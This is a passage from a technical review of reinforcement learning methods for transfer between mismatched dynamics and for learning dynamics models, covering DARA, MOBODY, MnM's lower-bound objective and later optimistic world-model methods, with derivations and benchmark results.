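Much of the later work concerns agents that learn only from recorded data and cannot interact with either domain. Liu and colleagues adapted DARC to this setting, and their version, DARA, is a standard baseline.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOBODY*, compared it with several alternatives on 32 tasks, made up of four walking robots under different levels of gravity and friction. Each task came with a million source transitions and only 5,000 target transitions. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert trained in the target. Dividing their totals by 32 gives these averages:

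| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BOSA | Keeps the policy to actions and transitions that the data support | 27.4 |
| DARA | Adds the reward correction to source data | 27.8 |
| IQL | Trains on source and target data together, with no correction | 28.2 |
| REAG | Changes source rewards in another way | 30.8 |
| MOBODY | Learns a model of the target and generates new data from it | 44.6 |

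DARA did no better on average than IQL, an ordinary method that learns from fixed data sets and ignores the shift. Guo, Yang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the log ratio can become ill-defined and destabilise training when the source and target dynamics barely overlap. Second, methods that penalise mismatched transitions learn mainly from regions where the domains agree, so they miss good target behaviour elsewhere.

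MOBODY tries to reach that behaviour by learning the target dynamics, which DARC was designed to avoid. It assumes that a robot can often reach the same next state in both domains but needs different actions to do so. A driver on ice, for example, may have to turn the wheel differently to reach the same point on the road. MOBODY therefore learns a separate encoding of actions for each domain and shares the rest of the model between them. The large source data set trains the shared part, and the 5,000 target transitions are needed only to learn the differences.

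MOBODY's gains were largest where the shift was large. On walker2d with five times the normal gravity, MOBODY scored 46 and DARA 5, although MOBODY's score varied widely between its three runs. With doubled friction, the two scored 74 and 73. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, every method scored below 10 at five times the normal gravity.

MOBODY's learned model was not always more accurate than a simpler model trained on the combined data. On the walker2d with half the normal gravity, its prediction error was 1.93, against 1.87 for the simpler model. MOBODY also still uses reward correction, as it trains on source transitions with DARA's corrected rewards, along with generated transitions and real target transitions.

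Other methods discard source transitions that fit the target badly, instead of lowering their rewards. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, argue that a filter should also consider how good the actions are. In one test on a hopper, half the source data came from a random policy on the same robot, and half came from an expert policy on a hopper with an enlarged head. An existing filter called IGDF kept only the random data, because its dynamics matched the target's, and the resulting policy scored 39. Their filter, DVDF, kept some of the expert data, and the resulting policy scored 67.

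DARA can in principle make the same trade-off, because it adds the penalty to the reward, and a transition's value may still outweigh the penalty. As in DARC, this depends on the size of the rewards. In the tests of DADiff (2026), selecting data worked on two robots where changing the rewards failed.

All of these experiments, from 2021 onwards, used a simulator as the target domain. The benchmark tasks usually change one property at a time, but Lyu and colleagues note that a real robot may differ from its simulator in several ways at once.

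## How MnM trains the model and the policy on one objective

DARC takes the source dynamics as fixed, and the DARC paper left learning them to future work. Eysenbach and colleagues took this up in MnM, published at NeurIPS in 2022. In MnM, the source domain is a model q(s′ | s, a) that the agent learns from its own experience, and the target domain is the real environment, with dynamics p(s′ | s, a).

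The shared objective had to be a lower bound on the true expected return, so that a policy with a high score in the model would be guaranteed to do well in reality. The ordinary return in a learned model gives no such guarantee. Earlier lower bounds either held only for models and policies close to the current ones or were practical only for small problems with discrete states.

### A lower bound on the true return

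MnM gives the agent an augmented reward for each transition in the model:

r̃(s, a, s′) = (1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log[p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)] − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

The middle term is DARC's Δr, with the learned model as the source. The last term is a constant. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model q and any policy π with positive rewards,

log E_p,π[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ E_q,π[Σ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

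The left side is the logarithm of the true expected return, and the right side is the augmented return in the model.

The proof starts by treating the discount as a probability 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step. The discounted return then equals the expected reward on the episode's last step, divided by 1 − γ. As in Eysenbach and Levine's robustness proof, the proof then rewrites the true return as an average over the model's trajectories, each weighted by the ratio of its probability under the real dynamics to its probability under the model.

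Jensen's inequality completes the argument. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound. The logarithm also turns the product of ratios into a sum. The imaginary episode reaches step t with probability γᵗ and ends there with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The log of the dynamics ratio is added at every step the episode reaches, but log r is added only at the last step, so only log r has the factor 1 − γ.

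Unlike DARC's theorem, this one has no support condition. If the model gives zero probability to a transition that can really happen, the bound leaves out the reward from it, which only lowers the bound because rewards are positive. If the model produces a transition that is impossible in reality, the bound falls to minus infinity, so it still holds but is useless.

### Why the best model is optimistic

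Suppose an action ends the episode at once and pays 1 or 9 with equal probability, so its true average reward is 5. With a single step, γ is 0 and the bound is the model's average of log r + log(p/q). An accurate model gives ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 9 = ln 3, which guarantees an average reward of only 3. Other models give these results:

| Model's probability of the reward 9 | Average reward in the model | Average reward guaranteed by the bound |
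|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |

The best model gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, proportional to each outcome's true probability times its reward. Its bound is exactly ln 5. The model is too optimistic, with an average reward of 8.2 before the correction, but the log ratio removes the excess.

This optimism affects which action the agent prefers. If another action always yields 4, an agent using the accurate model prefers it to the gamble, because ln 4 is greater than ln 3. The agent correctly prefers the gamble when it uses the optimistic model.

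The simple bound need not be tight over many steps. Suppose nothing is random, γ is 0.5, and a policy earns 1 on the first step and 9 on every later step. Its true return is 10. The bound is ln 6 under the true dynamics and infinitely low under any other model. A policy that earns 4 on every step has a true return of 8 and a bound of ln 8, so maximising the bound would select the worse policy, even with a perfect model.

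Eysenbach and colleagues describe a variant that removes this gap by replacing γᵗ with weights that the agent learns. In the example, the best weights put 0.1 on the first step and 0.9 on the later steps, and the bound becomes ln 10. In general, the best model for this variant gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. Such a model may need to remember earlier states, and they had no algorithm for training it. Their method uses the simple bound instead.

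### How the three parts learn

MnM trains a classifier, a policy and a model in a repeating cycle, and only occasionally collects new experience from the real environment.

The classifier estimates the log ratio of p to q. Each input is a real state and action with either the next state that actually followed or one drawn from the model. Each state-action pair therefore appears equally often in both kinds of example, so the classifier's odds equal the ratio of the two dynamics, and MnM does not need DARC's second classifier.

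The policy can train with any reinforcement learning algorithm on transitions from the model, using the augmented reward. The practical formula in the paper's main text leaves out the factor 1 − γ on log r, though the appendix includes it. At γ = 0.99, omitting this factor gives the task reward term 100 times as much weight relative to the classifier term.

The model starts from real states and actions and learns to generate next states s′ with a high value of

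V(s′) + log[C/(1 − C)],

where V(s′) is the augmented return the agent expects from s′ onwards, and C is the classifier's probability that the transition is real. The log odds reward realistic predictions, and V rewards predictions that lead to high returns. Without V, this would be close to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce examples that a classifier cannot tell from real ones.

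### Tests in small gridworlds

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested the theory in gridworlds, where they could calculate the quantities a robot would have to estimate. They compared MnM with Variational Model-Based Policy Optimization (VMBPO), a 2020 method that also trains the model and the policy on one objective. VMBPO does not take the logarithm of the reward. Its objective corresponds to the logarithm of the average exponentiated return, which is an upper bound on the expected return and favours risky policies.

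With VMBPO's temperature set to 1, the earlier gamble between 1 and 9 scores ln[(e + e⁹)/2], or about 8.3, so VMBPO would choose it over a certain reward of 8, even though its average reward is only 5. In a test with three states, one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. MnM learned to go to the safer state, which gave the higher return, while VMBPO chose the windy one.

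In a 10 × 10 gridworld with obstacles, a random action replaced the agent's choice half the time. MnM learned to reach the goal faster than VMBPO and faster than Q-learning (a standard algorithm) with a perfect model. In MnM's model, the random movements tended to push the agent towards the goal, which made the goal easier to find during practice. The researchers calculated this model from the true dynamics and the learned values, so the test supports optimism but does not show that MnM can learn such a model from data.

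They also reused the optimistic model for three new goals. For two, it worked about as well as the true dynamics. For the hardest, which required a route similar to the original task's, Q-learning succeeded only with the optimistic model.

In another experiment, MnM used a model too coarse to represent the obstacles. The model had to make the same predictions for every cell in a 3 × 3 block, so near a wall it predicted that the agent might pass through. The classifier term lowered the reward there, so the agent went around the wall. Without that term, the agent tried to go through the wall and never reached the goal.

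The classifier term mattered much less when the model had no such limit. In the 10 × 10 gridworld, removing the term had little effect and may have helped slightly, while removing the logarithm hurt performance badly. The researchers calculated the bound directly and found that it always stayed below the logarithm of the true return, as the theorem requires. VMBPO's objective was above that logarithm.

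### The robot tests use a different objective

The robot experiments used a modified method, MnM-approx. It trains the model as MnM does, but trains the policy to maximise the ordinary reward r, without the logarithm or the classifier term. The model and the policy therefore don't share an objective, and the lower bound no longer applies.

Eysenbach and colleagues made this change because the classifier term hurt performance in early tests, including one where a robot arm had to open a drawer. The term lowers the reward wherever the model is wrong, and a model is often wrong in places the agent has not yet explored. Many exploration methods instead reward the agent for visiting such places. The penalty makes more sense when an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot explore, and similar penalties have worked well in that setting.

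Dropping the correction brings back the problem in the one-step example, where the optimistic model predicted a return of 8.2 but the true return was 5. Mismatched No More notes that optimistic dynamics with the original reward overestimate the true return.

Their main comparison was with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which trains its model by maximum likelihood. MnM-approx updates its policy in the same way, so the comparison tests the new way of training the model. It found the following, with at least three random seeds per experiment:

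- On the half cheetah, the hopper and the walker2d, three standard tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, MnM-approx did about as well as MBPO and better than VMBPO.
- On four tasks with a robot claw from the ROBEL benchmark, MnM-approx did better than MBPO every time. MBPO struggled on three of them.
- On two of the four claw tasks, MnM-approx also did better than soft actor-critic, which uses no model.

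Eysenbach and colleagues think the claw results probably come from a more accurate model, since contact between the claw and an object is hard to predict. If so, the gain came from the GAN-like training rather than from optimism. The published comparisons do not remove the value term V on its own, so they cannot separate the two effects.

On the drawer task, MBPO's estimates of future reward grew very large during training, a sign of model exploitation, while those of MnM-approx were more accurate and stable. However, model training seems not to have converged in two of the five runs on that task. The robot experiments used only one-step predictions from real states, and longer sequences of predictions made the results steadily worse.

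The learned models were optimistic. In a pushing task, the modeled puck moved towards the robot arm before the arm touched it, and the modeled cheetah was more likely to stay upright after tripping than under the true dynamics. In theory, this should not happen, because both tasks are deterministic, and the best model of a deterministic task equals the true dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the optimism to the limited capacity of neural networks, which makes a deterministic environment appear random.

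Even the full method guarantees a lower bound only if the classifier is perfect. In the earlier gamble, the optimistic model assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If the classifier cannot distinguish real outcomes from generated ones, it gives every outcome a 0.5 probability of being real, so the log ratio is zero. The supposed lower bound is then 0.9 × ln 9, which corresponds to an average reward of 7.2, well above the true average of 5.

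### Later uses of a shared objective and of optimism

In 2022, Ghugare, Eysenbach and others extended MnM to models that predict a compact representation of each observation instead of the observation itself. Wei and colleagues describe this method, ALM, in their survey. An encoder produces the representation and trains on the same objective as the model and the policy. The objective's log ratio compares the encoding of the real next state with the model's prediction, so the encoder also learns to produce representations that are easy to predict.

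After 200,000 steps, a fifth of the usual training time, ALM clearly outperformed soft actor-critic and a model-based method with a maximum likelihood model on five simulated robot tasks. It tended to underestimate returns. The log ratio was crucial to ALM's results, whereas the researchers had to remove the classifier term in MnM's robot tests. Wei and colleagues expect ALM's model to be less specific to the task than MnM's, which suggests that a shared objective does not always require a biased model.

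Other researchers have kept the optimism without the lower bound. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) address a problem that control theorists studied decades ago: an agent that fits its model only to the results of its own actions may never discover that an action it avoids is better. Building on a 1982 method, they train the model mainly for accuracy but with a small preference for transitions that lead to high rewards. They add this preference to DreamerV3, a widely used agent that practises in a learned model.

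On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the average score rose from 97% to 153%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. On Krull, the average doubled while the median fell, so a few very good runs produced the increase. The optimistic version had a higher average on 14 games and a lower one on 11.

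The evidence is more convincing for games and control tasks where rewards are rare, which is where optimism should help most. On Private Eye, which requires a lot of exploration, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million samples. The policy receives no correction for the model's optimism, so the preference for optimism must be weak. Mete and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.0001, and performance on a sparse-reward task was poor at 0.1.

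*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent whose environment changes after training. The agent updates its model while it acts, favouring models that predict both the observed transitions and success in reaching the goal. In eight settings where the agent updated only the part of the model that predicts what happens next, this raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over an unchanged model, compared with 6.9 points when it updated for accuracy alone.

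Many of those changes were visual, such as blur or new colours. In a maze with altered mass and damping, the model succeeded 86% of the time without an update, which left little room to improve. In a navigation task with visual corruptions, both kinds of update reduced success.

Objective mismatch has returned in models that generate video for training robots. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that researchers often judge these models by how realistic the video looks, without using existing remedies from model-based reinforcement learning.

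In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train such a model directly to increase the return of the policy that learns in it. The policy first makes one update on generated video. The researchers then test the updated policy in a trusted simulator and calculate what change to the model would have improved that update. This full version needs 30 simulator trials for each update of the model. Another version needs no trials and instead weights the model's prediction errors according to which states the policy visits and how good its actions are there.

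The table shows averages over five robot manipulation benchmarks. WMPO trains its model to predict video frames, and RLVR-World adds a reward for correct predictions.

| Method | Success rate | Pixel error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 59.4% | 8.4 |
| RLVR-World | 64.7% | 7.2 |
| DRILL, cheaper version | 69.6% | 9.3 |
| DRILL, full version | 72.5% | 9.8 |
| DRILL, full version, starting from RLVR-World's model | 75.5% | 8.6 |

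The full version raised success by 13 points over WMPO, although its pixel error was 17% higher. This is strong evidence of objective mismatch in large models. Accuracy still helped, since the best results came from a model first trained to predict accurately. The simulator trials alone do not explain the gain, because a policy trained only on the same number of trials, without a model, succeeded about 25% of the time.

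DRILL addresses the same mismatch as MnM but without MnM's lower bound. Its convergence proof covers training the model for one fixed starting policy, not training both jointly. It also requires calculating how the model affects the policy's update, which MnM avoids. Kang and colleagues tested DRILL only in simulation and leave open how well it would work with physical robots.
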